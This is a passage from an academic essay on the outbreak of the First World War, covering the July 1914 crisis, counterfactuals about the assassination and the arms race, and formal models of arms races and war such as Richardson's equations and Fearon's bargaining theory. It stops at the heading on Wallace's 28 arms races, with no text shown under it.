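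On 7 July the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to provoke a war with an ultimatum that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. All of them except the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, thought a diplomatic victory would be worthless. They then waited more than two weeks to deliver the ultimatum, so they were not under pressure from railway timetables. Many soldiers were on leave to bring in the harvest, and recalling them would have alarmed other governments and endangered the food supply. The ministers also wanted Poincaré to leave St Petersburg first, so that he and the Tsar could not discuss the ultimatum in person.

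Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum on 23 July and gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Austria-Hungary's envoy in Belgrade had orders to break off relations whatever the answer. Serbia accepted almost every demand, and even the Kaiser thought every reason for war had gone. On 28 July, according to a timeline from Achieving the Dream, an American college network, he proposed a "Halt in Belgrade", in which Austria-Hungary would occupy the Serbian capital and then negotiate. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia the same day.

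### Russia and France

Russian ministers met on 24 July and decided to advise Serbia not to resist an invasion, to ask Vienna for more time and to seek the Tsar's permission to mobilise if necessary. From 26 July the army made secret preparations to speed up mobilisation. Russia ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary on 29 July and a general one on 30 July.

Russia could have limited itself to diplomatic support, as it had in 1909. The army's recovery made a firm policy easier to defend, but the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, took a hard line in official meetings while trying to let Sazonov know informally how weak the army still was. France could have urged restraint on its ally, but Poincaré thought Russia was being too soft and called its advice to Serbia an "abdication".

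War plans mattered more in St Petersburg than in Vienna. Russia mobilised more slowly than Germany, so its generals had good reason to start early and quietly. Sazonov wanted a partial mobilisation because he thought it would threaten only Austria-Hungary. The generals objected that it would disrupt a general mobilisation if they needed one later. He therefore had to choose between a partial mobilisation that might prove inadequate and a general one that would also threaten Germany.

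In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Trachtenberg thinks the first Russian measures were very risky, and that the Russians knew it, or they would not have tried to hide them. German intelligence found out anyway, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day. The political scientist Dale Copeland replies that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia, so the exact order of the mobilisations is a distraction. This is a good point about responsibility, but Bethmann Hollweg's behaviour on 30 July suggests that German preferences were less settled than Copeland allows.

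### The attack through Belgium and British entry

Once Russia was mobilising, the Schlieffen Plan left Germany little time to defeat France first. German troops also had to seize Liège before the Belgians could prepare to defend it. In *The Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) gives this as one reason why mobilisation meant war for Germany. Russia could mobilise its army and keep it behind the frontier, but the German plan required an invasion of neutral Belgium almost at once.

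Germany's alternatives were to stand on the defensive or to fight only Russia. The Kaiser tried to choose the second on 1 August by sending the whole army east, after the German ambassador in London misunderstood Grey and reported that Britain might stay neutral. Moltke protested that he could not improvise a new deployment for so many men, and the idea lapsed when the mistake became clear. The plan had severely narrowed Germany's choice by then, but the general staff had been preparing to go through Belgium for years before the land arms race began. The race made the plan more urgent because the Russian railways were improving.

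Britain had the most freedom of action. Grey refused to commit himself until the end of July, partly because the cabinet was divided and partly because he feared that a promise would make France and Russia more willing to risk war. On 29 July he warned Germany that Britain would probably intervene, but also offered to obtain "every possible satisfaction" for Austria-Hungary. Two days later he was ready to tell France and Russia that if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would leave them to the consequences. Albertini thought the offers showed skill but came about a week too late. Germany then invaded Belgium as part of its plan for a quick victory over France, which gave most of the British cabinet the reason for war it had lacked and helped bring Britain in.

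### War by timetable

In *War by Timetable* (1969), Taylor argued that mobilisation plans had taken the decision away from governments. Each army relied on railways to bring its reservists to the front, on schedules its staff had worked out in great detail. A government that stopped or changed its schedule would be exposed while its rivals kept mobilising. Barbara Tuchman wrote in her widely read *The Guns of August* (1962) that the heads of state tried to back away, "but the pull of military schedules dragged them forward."

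The last days of July give this account some support. At three in the morning on 30 July, Bethmann Hollweg demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement, and told Vienna that Germany would not let itself be dragged "wantonly and without regard to our advice, into a world conflagration." Grey was making his offers at about the same time. Russia's general mobilisation ended these efforts before anyone knew whether they would work.

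But the blank cheque and the ultimatum came before any great power had mobilised, and without them there would have been no crisis for mobilisation to accelerate. Political leaders also interfered with the mobilisation schedules when they had a reason to. On the evening of 29 July the Tsar cancelled a general mobilisation after a message from the Kaiser, then reinstated it the next day. Poincaré kept French troops back from the frontier even though Joseph Joffre, the chief of staff, warned that France would lose "ten to twelve miles" of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Bethmann Hollweg waited for Russia to mobilise first so that Germany would appear to be defending itself. On 1 August the Prussian war ministry was reportedly furious that this had lost Germany a day.

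Trachtenberg also disputes the timetable story's assumption that diplomacy was heading for a settlement until military preparations interrupted it. Bethmann Hollweg had believed that Russia might be bluffing, and he changed course only after he learned of its partial mobilisation. The preparations had frightened the diplomats into negotiating. More time might not have been enough either, because no government had given much thought to terms that would satisfy Austria-Hungary and leave Serbia independent.

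The mobilization timetables probably shortened the crisis by several days, just as two governments had begun to look for a way out. But the timetables don't explain why those governments took so long to start looking.

### The cult of the offensive

Short delays frightened generals because they believed that whoever attacked first and fastest would win. Van Evera calls this belief the cult of the offensive and argues that it was a main cause of the war. Machine guns, better rifles, barbed wire and railways had strengthened defenders, as several wars since the 1860s had shown. European armies nevertheless adopted offensive doctrines between 1892 and 1913.

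The French general Ferdinand Foch claimed to prove that better firearms helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference is 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and the calculation ignores that the attackers are crossing open ground while the defenders are under cover.

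Van Evera identifies five dangers that arise when people think attacking is easy. States become more expansionist and depend more on their allies, because conquest looks easier and they feel less safe. They gain more by mobilising or striking first. They worry more about small expected changes in relative strength, which makes preventive war more attractive. They take greater diplomatic risks, and they keep more secrets. The effect on preventive war is the most relevant to the arms race. If German leaders had understood how well a defending army could hold out, they would have had less reason to fear the army that Russia planned to have by 1917.

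Van Evera argues that the war was also pre-emptive, widening the term to include mobilising first as well as striking first. He shows that leaders thought a lead of one to three days could matter. On 30 July, for example, Moltke urged Austria-Hungary to mobilise because "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". Van Evera admits that direct evidence about motives is scarce, so he has to infer them. Jack Snyder, whose research he draws on, traced the offensive plans to the biases of the general staffs, which had professional reasons to prefer attacking.

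Critics doubt that the German generals were so confident. The historian Stig Förster, whose work Trachtenberg uses, found general staff studies concluding that it was "absolutely unachievable" to surround and destroy the French army. In May 1914 Conrad asked Moltke what he would do if the attack in the west failed and the Russians invaded from the east. Moltke shrugged and answered, "I shall do what I can. We do not have superiority over the French." He and some of his colleagues thought the war might be long and exhausting. Van Evera can cite more optimistic predictions, including a report from Berlin that the general staff expected to defeat France within four weeks, but soldiers have reasons to sound confident in front of politicians and foreign diplomats.

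The criticism weakens the claim that Germany went to war because it expected an easy victory. It weakens the claim about preventive war less, since a general can doubt his own offensive and still fear his enemy's. The bigger limitation is that most of the offensive doctrines were in place during the crises of 1909, 1911 and 1912, which ended without a general war. The cult of the offensive therefore explains why a crisis was dangerous better than it explains why the crisis of 1914 led to a general war.

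### What "without it, no war" means

The claim that the war would not have happened without the assassination is both a counterfactual and a claim about necessity. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, explain that the two are logically the same. X is a necessary condition for Y if Y would not have occurred without X or, in a weaker version, would have been very unlikely. They contrast this with a contributing factor, which belongs to a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, although another set without that factor could also have produced it. If some other event could have set off the same war, the assassination was only a contributing factor.

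In his own chapter of the book, Jack Levy lists five conditions that were each necessary for the war. Germany had to assume that Britain would stay neutral in the early stages, and it had to support Austria-Hungary. Russia had to intervene. Sazonov had to believe that a partial mobilisation would not lead to a general war, and Russia had to mobilise in some form before Germany would. Armaments influenced several of these conditions, but none of the five is itself an army or a fleet. Two are mistaken beliefs that a single clear conversation might have corrected.

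A war looks accidental if it depended on a long list of necessary conditions, since every one of them had to hold. The historian Paul Schroeder wrote in 1972 that the First World War was instead "massively overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. If so, removing one cause might not have prevented the war.

Scholars use several tests to tell serious counterfactuals from idle ones, some of which Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out in 1996. The imagined change should be as small as possible. It should also be compatible with everything left unchanged, so one cannot give the Kaiser a peaceful temperament and keep the rest of his policy. Each later step needs a reason, and one must ask whether something else would have produced the same result. The outcome must be defined as carefully as the cause, because "this war in August 1914" is much easier to prevent than "a general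 war before 1917". Finally, the condition should not be trivial, like the internal combustion engine in Taylor's example, which is necessary for road accidents but does not explain why any particular one happened.

### Lebow, Thompson and Schroeder

The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow argued in *Contingency, Catalysts, and International System Change* (2000) that largely separate chains of events had changed the outlook of leaders in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg, and that these chains met in 1914 by chance. He had already argued in 1984 that without the assassination Germany would probably still have been at peace in 1917. By then, he thought, it would no longer have been able to fight a war on two fronts.

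William Thompson, another political scientist, thinks the trigger was easier to replace. In a chapter in Goertz and Levy's book, he describes Europe in 1913 as a set of interacting rivalries, where a quarrel in one could spread to the rest. He compares the outbreak of war to what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a system accident. In a complicated and closely connected system such as a nuclear power station, small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw. An engineer can tell that the design makes accidents likely without knowing which fault will cause the next one.

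Thompson and Lebow both think that several lines of development came together and that small events could have large effects. They differ over how often an event like the assassination would have come along, and how many such events would have been enough to start the war. Thompson is clearly right that Europe had many possible triggers. But several of them, including two Balkan wars, came in the years before 1914, and as the moderator of Cambridge University Press' *Beginning the Great War* (2014) pointed out, governments managed those earlier Balkan crises without a general war. A theory that Europe was ready for a general war has to explain why one did not break out in 1912. Thompson's best answer is that the rivalries became more closely linked over time, and the statistical evidence on rivalry bears on whether he is right.

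Schroeder asks instead what could have kept the peace, and concludes that leaders would have had to do so many things differently that they could hardly have avoided war. In his view, the rules great powers then followed excluded most of what was necessary. This is a useful corrective to accounts that treat peace as the natural state. However, war could have been hard to avoid for ever but easy to avoid in 1914, and Schroeder's argument better supports the claim that it was hard to avoid for ever.

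### No assassination

The archduke could have survived with only a small change to the facts. One conspirator had already thrown a bomb that morning, and it bounced off the car. Nobody seems to have told the leading driver about a later change of route, and the archduke's car stopped to reverse directly in front of Gavrilo Princip. Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* starts from accidents of this kind, such as a jammed pistol or a driver who keeps going. According to The Washington Times (2014), he develops one better and one worse history of the following century. Since the same small change can lead to such different centuries, there is good reason to stop the thought experiment after two or three years.

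Without the assassination, Franz Ferdinand would have been alive when the next crisis began. He had opposed a war with Serbia and clashed with Conrad over it, so his murder gave the war party in Vienna a pretext and removed an opponent. Few other incidents could have done both. He was also heir to Franz Joseph, who was born in 1830. If the emperor had still died in November 1916, Franz Ferdinand would have taken the throne just before 1917, the year the German generals dreaded. His accession might have brought its own dangers, since the Hungarians feared his plans for reform. When the French ambassador asked in May 1914 what Russia would do if the old emperor stepped down, a leading member of the Russian government replied that Russia would have to annex the Austrian province of Galicia.

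Levy draws the opposite conclusion from Lebow's point about 1917. He argues that if German leaders knew their chance of winning would soon disappear, they would have created another pretext while they still had time. Both men assume that the arms race continues in the counterfactual, but Lebow thinks Russia's new soldiers and railways would eventually have made a German war impossible, while Levy thinks they would have pushed Germany into one first.

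The evidence from June 1914 favours Lebow, at least for the next few years. Bethmann Hollweg knew about the Russian programme and still said that the time for a preventive war had passed, and Moltke could not start one without him. A substitute for Sarajevo would have had to involve Austria-Hungary directly, so that Germany could rely on its ally, and make Russia look like the aggressor, so that German socialists would fight. It would also have had to happen within about three years and persuade a reluctant chancellor.

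Such an event was possible. Dragutin Dimitrijević, the head of Serbian military intelligence, was behind both the Sarajevo plot and a failed attempt to kill Franz Joseph in 1910, and he might well have tried again. So although the assassination was very close to a necessary condition for war in August 1914, it was probably only a contributing factor, if an unusually effective one, for a general war at some point before 1917, and any precise probability for this second claim would be a guess.

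### No arms race

Imagining 1914 without the arms race means changing hundreds of decisions over a decade or more, so one has to specify which. If Tirpitz had never built his fleet, British policy would have been different from about 1900. Removing only the army laws of 1912 and 1913 leaves the fleet and the Entente in place. It also matters which countries hold back. France and Russia would have overtaken Germany sooner if it alone had stopped building up its forces, and Germany could have threatened them more safely if only they had stopped. People usually have in mind mutual restraint, with each government spending roughly what it spent in 1904.

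Mutual restraint in arms would have removed the forecasts that worried Bethmann Hollweg, and a weaker Russia might have abandoned Serbia again. But Austria-Hungary would still have feared Serbia and been allied with Germany. Germany might also still have intended to march through Belgium, since smaller armies can follow offensive plans too.

The main difficulty is that governments had reasons for arming. Germany passed its army laws of 1912 and 1913 in response to events in Morocco and the Balkans. To imagine Germany without those laws, one must also imagine that the events turned out differently or that they frightened German leaders less. But leaders calm enough to do without the laws might also have refused to give the blank cheque. If peace then lasts in the imagined 1914, one cannot tell whether smaller armies or calmer leaders preserved it. Imagining that the archduke survived causes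 no such problem, because the assassin's pistol could have jammed without any change in what the Kaiser or the Tsar wanted.

Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as what would have changed if France and Russia had failed to agree on their railway programme in December 1913, perhaps because of a quarrel over money. The alliances, the Balkan rivalry and the German war plan could all have stayed the same. Bethmann Hollweg could not have cited the railways to Riezler in July as a reason for acting. He would still have worried about the larger Russian army and about losing an ally. He might have taken the same risk, but with less reason to think that waiting was more dangerous than war.

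## How arming could lead to war: the models

Grey and Bethmann Hollweg both linked armaments to war. Grey described governments that frightened one another a little more each year, while Bethmann Hollweg worried about the date when Russia would finish its railways. Theorists have since turned both ideas into models. A model leaves out nearly everything that happened in 1914, but it should include the step from arming to fighting, which is missing from the most famous one.

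### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began, while he was there, to describe the causes of war in equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that Richardson quoted Grey, and the equations are close to a mathematical version of Grey's argument. If x is the armaments of one side, y those of the other, and t is time in years, then

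dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left-hand side of each equation is the speed at which a side adds to its forces. A side arms faster the more weapons its rival has, and k and l measure how strongly each side reacts. It arms more slowly the heavier the burden of its own forces, and α and β measure this fatigue. The constants g and h stand for grievances, and are negative for a side that is content. If both sides scrapped all their weapons while a grievance remained, x and y would be zero but g or h would still be positive, so arming would start again. Richardson concluded that disarmament cannot last unless the grievances are settled.

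Forces stop changing when ky + g = αx and lx + h = βy. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, works out what happens near that point of balance. Let X and Y be the distances of the two sides from their balancing levels. The grievances then cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. The solutions grow or shrink like e^(λt), where

λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0

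This equation always has two real roots, whose sum is −(α + β) and whose product is αβ − kl. If αβ is greater than kl, both roots are negative and any disturbance dies away. If αβ is less than kl, one root is positive and the disturbance keeps growing. Grievances shift the point of balance but do not affect whether it is stable.

The condition also makes sense without the algebra. Suppose one side adds one ship for some outside reason. The other will eventually want l/β more ships in reply, and the first will then want k/α times that number. If kl/αβ is less than one, each side's additions get smaller with every round.

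The model is stable when fatigue is stronger than fear, as with α = β = 2, k = l = 1 and g = h = 10. Two identical sides that start with no forces then each follow dx/dt = 10 − x. They have 6.3 units after one year and 9.5 after three, and they level off at 10. If the coefficients are swapped, so that k = l = 2 and α = β = 1, each side follows dx/dt = 10 + x and has 17 units after one year, 191 after three and 1,474 after five.

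An arms race can run away even if neither side has a grievance. With the second set of coefficients and both sides content (g = h = −10), the balance is at 10 units each. If both start with 11, they have 30 after three years, and if both start with 9, they disarm completely in a little over two years. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is "really only defensiveness".

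The condition also applies to Tirpitz's plan if the equations are read as describing how each side adjusts towards the level of arms it wants, a reading Smith allows. Tirpitz wanted a fleet two-thirds as strong as Britain's. If Britain had been content with exactly one and a half times Germany's strength, the two aims would have been just compatible. If Britain wanted more, no pair of fleets could have satisfied both governments, and the race would have continued until one of them ran short of money or gave up its target.

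Richardson also tried a version in which each side responds to the gap between the two forces instead of the size of the enemy's force. Because this version is always stable and arms races do occur, he judged it inadequate, though he did not doubt that this kind of rivalry had some effect.

### The budgets of 1909–13

In the runaway example with grievances, the point of balance is at −10 units, but negative armaments have no obvious meaning. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, dealt with this by redefining x as threats minus co-operation. In practice, he measured this as each alliance's defence budget minus its exports to the other side, treating the exports as constant.

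He tested the equations on France and Russia against Germany and Austria-Hungary. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients, so that k = l and α = β. Adding the equations together then gives the prediction that the yearly rise in the four countries' combined budget, plotted against the budget itself, should fall on a straight line with a slope of k − α. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* reproduces his figures, and the last column below is calculated from them.

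| Year | Combined budget (£ million) | Rise on the year before | Excess over £195 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199.2 | | 4.2 |
| 1910 | 204.8 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| 1911 | 214.9 | 10.1 | 19.9 |
| 1912 | 238.7 | 23.8 | 43.7 |
| 1913 | 289.0 | 50.3 | 94.0 |

The four points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year, which reaches zero at about £195 million. The slope is positive, so k is larger than α and the race is a runaway one. Richardson took £195 million to be the amount of defence spending that goodwill between the alliances would just have offset. Their spending was about £4 million above that amount in 1909, and the excess roughly doubled every year. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes him admitting that he had been "incredulous about the marvelously good fit" since first drawing the diagram.

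He was right to be suspicious, because the fit shows that spending accelerated but is weak evidence about why. It rests on only four points, and combining the budgets hides what each side did. If the two alliances had reacted to each other in the same way, the gap between their budgets should have changed by less each year until it settled. Instead, the Franco-Russian lead grew by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million, and fell by £6.9 million in 1913, when Germany passed its second army law. Germany spent slightly less in 1911 than in 1909, although French and Russian spending had risen by £12.5 million. Germany's later increases followed the crises in Morocco and the Balkans, but Richardson's version of the model treats grievances as constant. Smith adds that exponential growth can also come from pressures inside each country, or from two countries responding to a third.

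### Why a runaway race is not yet a war

If the line had continued, the four countries would have been spending over £1,900 million in 1917, nearly seven times as much as in 1913. Something would have had to stop the growth, but the equations do not show that it would have been a war. A critic, Professor Piaggio, told Richardson that an infinite arms bill seemed more naturally to mean bankruptcy. Richardson replied that no state had ever gone bankrupt through an arms race, and that the strain of mutual threats becomes so great that people feel relief when war breaks out. He may have been right about the strain, but this is a guess about psychology and not part of the model, in which, as Smith notes, nobody ever decides to use force.

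Richardson knew that his equations left a lot out, and he called them a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". In *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, Richardson (1951) counted only three great arms races, too few for statistics. Two had ended in the wars of 1914 and 1939, and the third was still going on. He therefore returned to motives and added a term for submissiveness to the equations, because governments arm partly to intimidate their enemies and sometimes succeed, as with Russia in 1909. The third race later ended without a war between the United States and the Soviet Union.

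### The security dilemma and the spiral

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis studied what happens when people do stop to think but cannot be sure of one another. He begins with Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, although any one of them could leave to chase a rabbit. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay goes after the rabbit. For states that are satisfied with what they have, mutual disarmament is the stag. Some officials did not even consider mutual restraint. In 1903 a British army memorandum compared the results if Britain alone built a railway near the Persian-Afghan border, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

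The security dilemma makes co-operation harder for states than for hunters. Grey told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. He was right, but the British fleet could seize Germany's colonies and trade in any quarrel, as the Germans knew.

The dilemma becomes a spiral when governments fail to see it. A government that knows its own weapons are for defence tends to assume that its rivals know this too. If a rival objects or arms in reply, the government concludes that the rival is aggressive and builds more. Two states that want only to keep what they have can become enemies this way.

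How bad the dilemma gets depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending. If a pound spent on defence offsets more than a pound spent on attack, each side can answer a build-up with a smaller one, and the race settles down. This is Richardson's stable case, which Jervis reaches by a different argument. If attacking is easier, each reply has to be larger than the build-up it answers. Striking first also brings an advantage, which matters in a crisis even if the arms race has stopped. Jervis thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well because governments expected the attacker to win quickly, and so reacted sharply to every increase in the other side's forces.

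Navies, by contrast, had little to gain from striking first, because submarines, mines and coastal guns made it nearly impossible to attack an enemy fleet in harbour. In August 1914 each navy prepared to defend itself. The Anglo-German race could therefore make the two countries hostile without giving either an urgent reason to strike.

### Deterrence

Deterrence theory leads to the opposite advice. On this view, a state attacks when it expects to gain, and a well-armed target reduces that gain, so the danger comes from failing to keep up. Some Americans who wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb argued, in a passage Jervis quotes, that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got it first.

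Spiral theorists and deterrence theorists disagree mostly about what the rival wants. Spiral theorists see a frightened rival that more weapons will provoke, while deterrence theorists see an ambitious one that restraint will tempt. Jervis accepts that a state can mistake either kind of rival for the other. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany that was satisfied with the existing order. If the spiral theory is right, war should become more likely when both sides build up, and a state that holds back should calm its rival. If deterrence theory is right, matched build-ups should keep the peace, and war should follow when one side falls behind.

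The war of 1914 fits either theory. Russia armed so that it could stand firm, and its arming frightened Germany, as a spiral theorist would expect. But Germany acted before the Russian programme was complete, so a deterrence theorist can reply that Russia armed too late. Forces that would deter an enemy once ready may provoke him while they are being built. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes a similar case in 1939. The other powers had sped up their rearmament after the Munich agreement, and Hitler, accepting that delay now favoured his enemies, risked a general war.

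### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

Neither theory explains why two governments would fight instead of making a deal. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrates the problem with two players dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average (half of $100, less the $20), so any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than a fight. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and war would cost sides A and B shares cA and cB of the prize, both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between p − cA and p + cB.

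War always harms both sides, so rational governments should always have some bargain that both prefer to fighting. Even if a government expected to gain from war, or nothing prevented it from attacking, that does not explain why it failed to reach such a bargain. Fearon makes the same objection to the usual spiral argument, in which arming makes a rival so insecure that it attacks. The argument does not explain why the two governments could not negotiate.

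He finds two convincing explanations. One is that each state knows more than its rival about its own strength and resolve, and has a reason to exaggerate both. If the two players above were each certain of winning, each would demand at least $80, and no split would satisfy both. Arms races create many secrets of this kind, as the British found when they tried to see into the shipyard at Danzig. But Fearon knows of no clear case in which leaders took a rival's firmness in a crisis as a sign that their own side was less likely to win, though they often revised their views of how willing the rival was to fight. So secrets about resolve have probably mattered more in crises than secrets about weapons.

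The other explanation is that a state may be unable to commit itself to a deal. An advantage in striking first creates this problem. If whoever attacks first in the $100 game wins 60 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $40, and only splits that give each player at least $40 are safe. If the first attacker wins 80 per cent of the time, attacking is worth $60 to either player, so keeping both at peace would take $120. Fearon doubts that the generals of 1914 were in this extreme position, since they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage of moving first left less room for agreement and made other problems harder to solve.

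### A war to avoid a worse peace

Fearon also treats preventive war as a commitment problem. Powell's version of the argument, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year.

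If the declining state fights now, it can expect 60 per cent of 80, or 48 a year, and the rising state can expect 32. Both would be better off with a permanent split that gave the declining state 55 and the rising state 45. But next year the rising state could expect 70 per cent of 80, or 56 a year, from a war. It would then insist on at least 56, leaving the declining state with 44 at most. The rising state can promise today to stick to 45, but nobody can enforce the promise.

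The rising state can offer at most the whole 100 this year. The declining state must then choose between a war worth 48 a year and a peace worth 100 this year and 44 a year afterwards. If it values the distant future as much as the present, peace is worth more in total at first, the totals are equal after 14 years, and war is worth more over any longer period.

Powell's condition for war between very patient states is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the expected shift in the chance of victory and d is the fraction that war destroys. Here the declining state loses 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 of the prize a year from the shift, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys. If its chance of winning were going to fall only to 40 per cent, it would lose 0.16. The rising state would then demand 48, leaving 52, and the declining state would do better to accept. The threshold in this example is a fall of 25 percentage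 points.

War happens much more easily in Fearon's own version, which treats the cost of war, c, as a one-time loss and lets the rising state make all the demands. If p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the value of next year relative to this year, war follows when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)². With the chances used above and δ at 0.9, the declining state attacks unless the war would cost it more than 23 years' worth of the entire prize. The threshold is this high because the state bears the cost of war once, while the benefits of winning last for ever. Powell's assumption that war does permanent damage is more realistic, and it fits better with the many shifts in power that have passed without a war.

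In both versions, the declining state goes to war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. Fearon applies this to German fears of Russia. A stronger Russia might never have invaded anyone, but it could have pressed harder in the Balkans and endangered Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise not to do so would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this logic made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not produce the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

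The model also suggests that a rising state may gain by limiting its own strength if that persuades its rival not to attack. Fearon interprets the old practice of compensating other powers for one's conquests this way. A Russian decision to postpone the strategic railways might have been more believable than a promise of restraint, since Germany could have watched for work to resume and would have had years of warning. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to states competing to build superintelligent AI.

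In this model, an arms race is dangerous when one side is pulling ahead, whatever the size of the two arsenals. If both states double their forces and their chances of victory stay the same, neither has a new reason to fight. A state can pull ahead simply because its economy is growing, as Russia's was before 1914.

### When deterrence costs more than war

Powell describes another route to war that does not require any shift in the balance. Two equal states might each have an income of 50 a year and spend 15 of it on deterring the other, leaving each with 35 to live on. If a war would destroy a fifth of their combined income but let the winner disarm, each could expect half of the remaining 80, or 40. Both states would then rather fight than keep paying for deterrence.

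Here the race itself can cause the war, because each increase in spending makes peace less attractive. This gives Richardson's remark about relief a rational basis. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. But he did not start a war, and the United States kept paying for deterrence. The mechanism is even less convincing for 1914, when arms were a lighter burden and German leaders were thinking about the balance of forces, not the money victory would save.

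### Arming that answers a danger and arming that creates one

In both preventive war and the spiral, it is unclear how much to blame the weapons, since a government may have had good reasons to build them. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), the political scientist Charles Glaser starts by asking whether a build-up was the best way for a state to protect itself. If it was, the danger came from the state's surroundings, and the build-up may have been worth the risk even if it provoked a war. If the state could have been safer with fewer or different weapons, the build-up created an avoidable danger. This happens when a government misreads its rivals, or when an industry or a military service gets more than the country needs.

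Tirpitz's fleet is a good candidate for the second case, since it helped turn Britain into an enemy and domestic interests kept the programme going. Russia's rearmament looks more like the first. Russia had a sound reason to want a stronger army after 1909, although its planned railways were among the things that most frightened German leaders.

Glaser's distinction works better for judging policy than for establishing causes. If Russia was right to rearm, but Germany would have stayed at peace had Russia not done so, then Russia's rearmament was both sensible and a cause of the war. Whether arming is sensible also depends on whose interests one considers. Each state may be doing the best it can given what the other is doing, even though both would be safer if they both stopped arming.

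### Steps to war

In the models so far, it doesn't matter what the two sides are quarrelling over. John Vasquez argues that it matters a great deal, in *The War Puzzle* (1993) and later, with Paul Senese, in *The Steps to War* (2008). In their theory, the underlying cause of most wars between neighbours is a dispute over territory. Many such disputes end peacefully, and the outcome depends on how leaders handle them. If one side's leaders look for allies, build up their forces and make threats, the other side does the same. Each step makes both sides feel less secure and strengthens hard-line politicians. Crises then recur, and eventually one escalates to war.

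Vasquez calls arms races proximate causes because they come between the territorial dispute and the war. The same race is an underlying cause if one looks back from the outbreak of war in August 1914. He does not think a race alone is likely to end in war, but it adds to the danger that the dispute, alliances and earlier crises have already created.

The theory fits the differences between the arms races before 1914 quite well. France and Germany had fought over Alsace-Lorraine, and Austria-Hungary and Serbia both wanted Bosnia. Britain and Germany had no comparable quarrel over land. Fearon's work helps explain why land is special. Giving up a strategic position weakens a state in the next negotiation, so it may refuse even a small concession. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more, and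 the two countries went to war.

The theory's weakness is that bitter enemies are likely to take all the steps anyway. Alliances, arms races and repeated crises may reflect two states' hostility without increasing it.

### What each model would lead one to observe

Almost all of these models can explain the outbreak of war in 1914, so the 1914 case cannot be used to choose between them. Their predictions differ for races in which both sides kept pace, build-ups that a rival did not answer, and rivals that had no territory in dispute.

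| Model | What one should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Richardson's runaway race | Each side's spending follows the other's, and wars come after races that are speeding up |
| Spiral (Jervis) | Mutual build-ups make war more likely even between satisfied states, especially when attack looks easy; restraint by one side calms the other |
| Deterrence | Matched build-ups keep the peace, and wars begin where one side has fallen behind |
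| Preventive war (Fearon, Powell) | The side that expects to decline starts the war or accepts the risk of it, before its rival has finished arming; evenly paced races end peacefully |
| Burden of deterrence (Powell) | War becomes more likely as military spending takes a larger share of income, even if the balance is steady |
| Rational or excessive arming (Glaser) | Among states that face similar dangers, war is more common where governments built more than they needed, or the wrong weapons |
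| Steps to war (Vasquez) | Arms races end in war mainly between states with a territorial dispute, and more often if they also have rival alliances and a history of crises |

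## Disputes, arms races and war: the counts

Nearly every model of how arming leads to war can explain 1914, so political scientists have also looked for the connection across many cases. They usually study militarised disputes, which are confrontations in which a state threatens, displays or uses force. They list the disputes over a long period, check whether the two sides in each had been in an arms race beforehand, and record whether the dispute ended in war. If arms races make war more likely, disputes that followed one should have ended in war at a higher rate than other disputes.

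This design tests a narrower claim than "arms races cause wars". The list leaves out races that never led to a dispute, so the counts cannot show whether some races kept the peace by discouraging disputes. In a 1989 article reproduced in *Literature Review* (2011), the political scientist James Morrow calls the claim being tested the "tinderbox hypothesis". It holds that an arms race need not start a war, but leaves the two states in a condition where a small dispute can. On this hypothesis, the race is an underlying cause and the dispute is the trigger.

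### Wallace's 28 arms races

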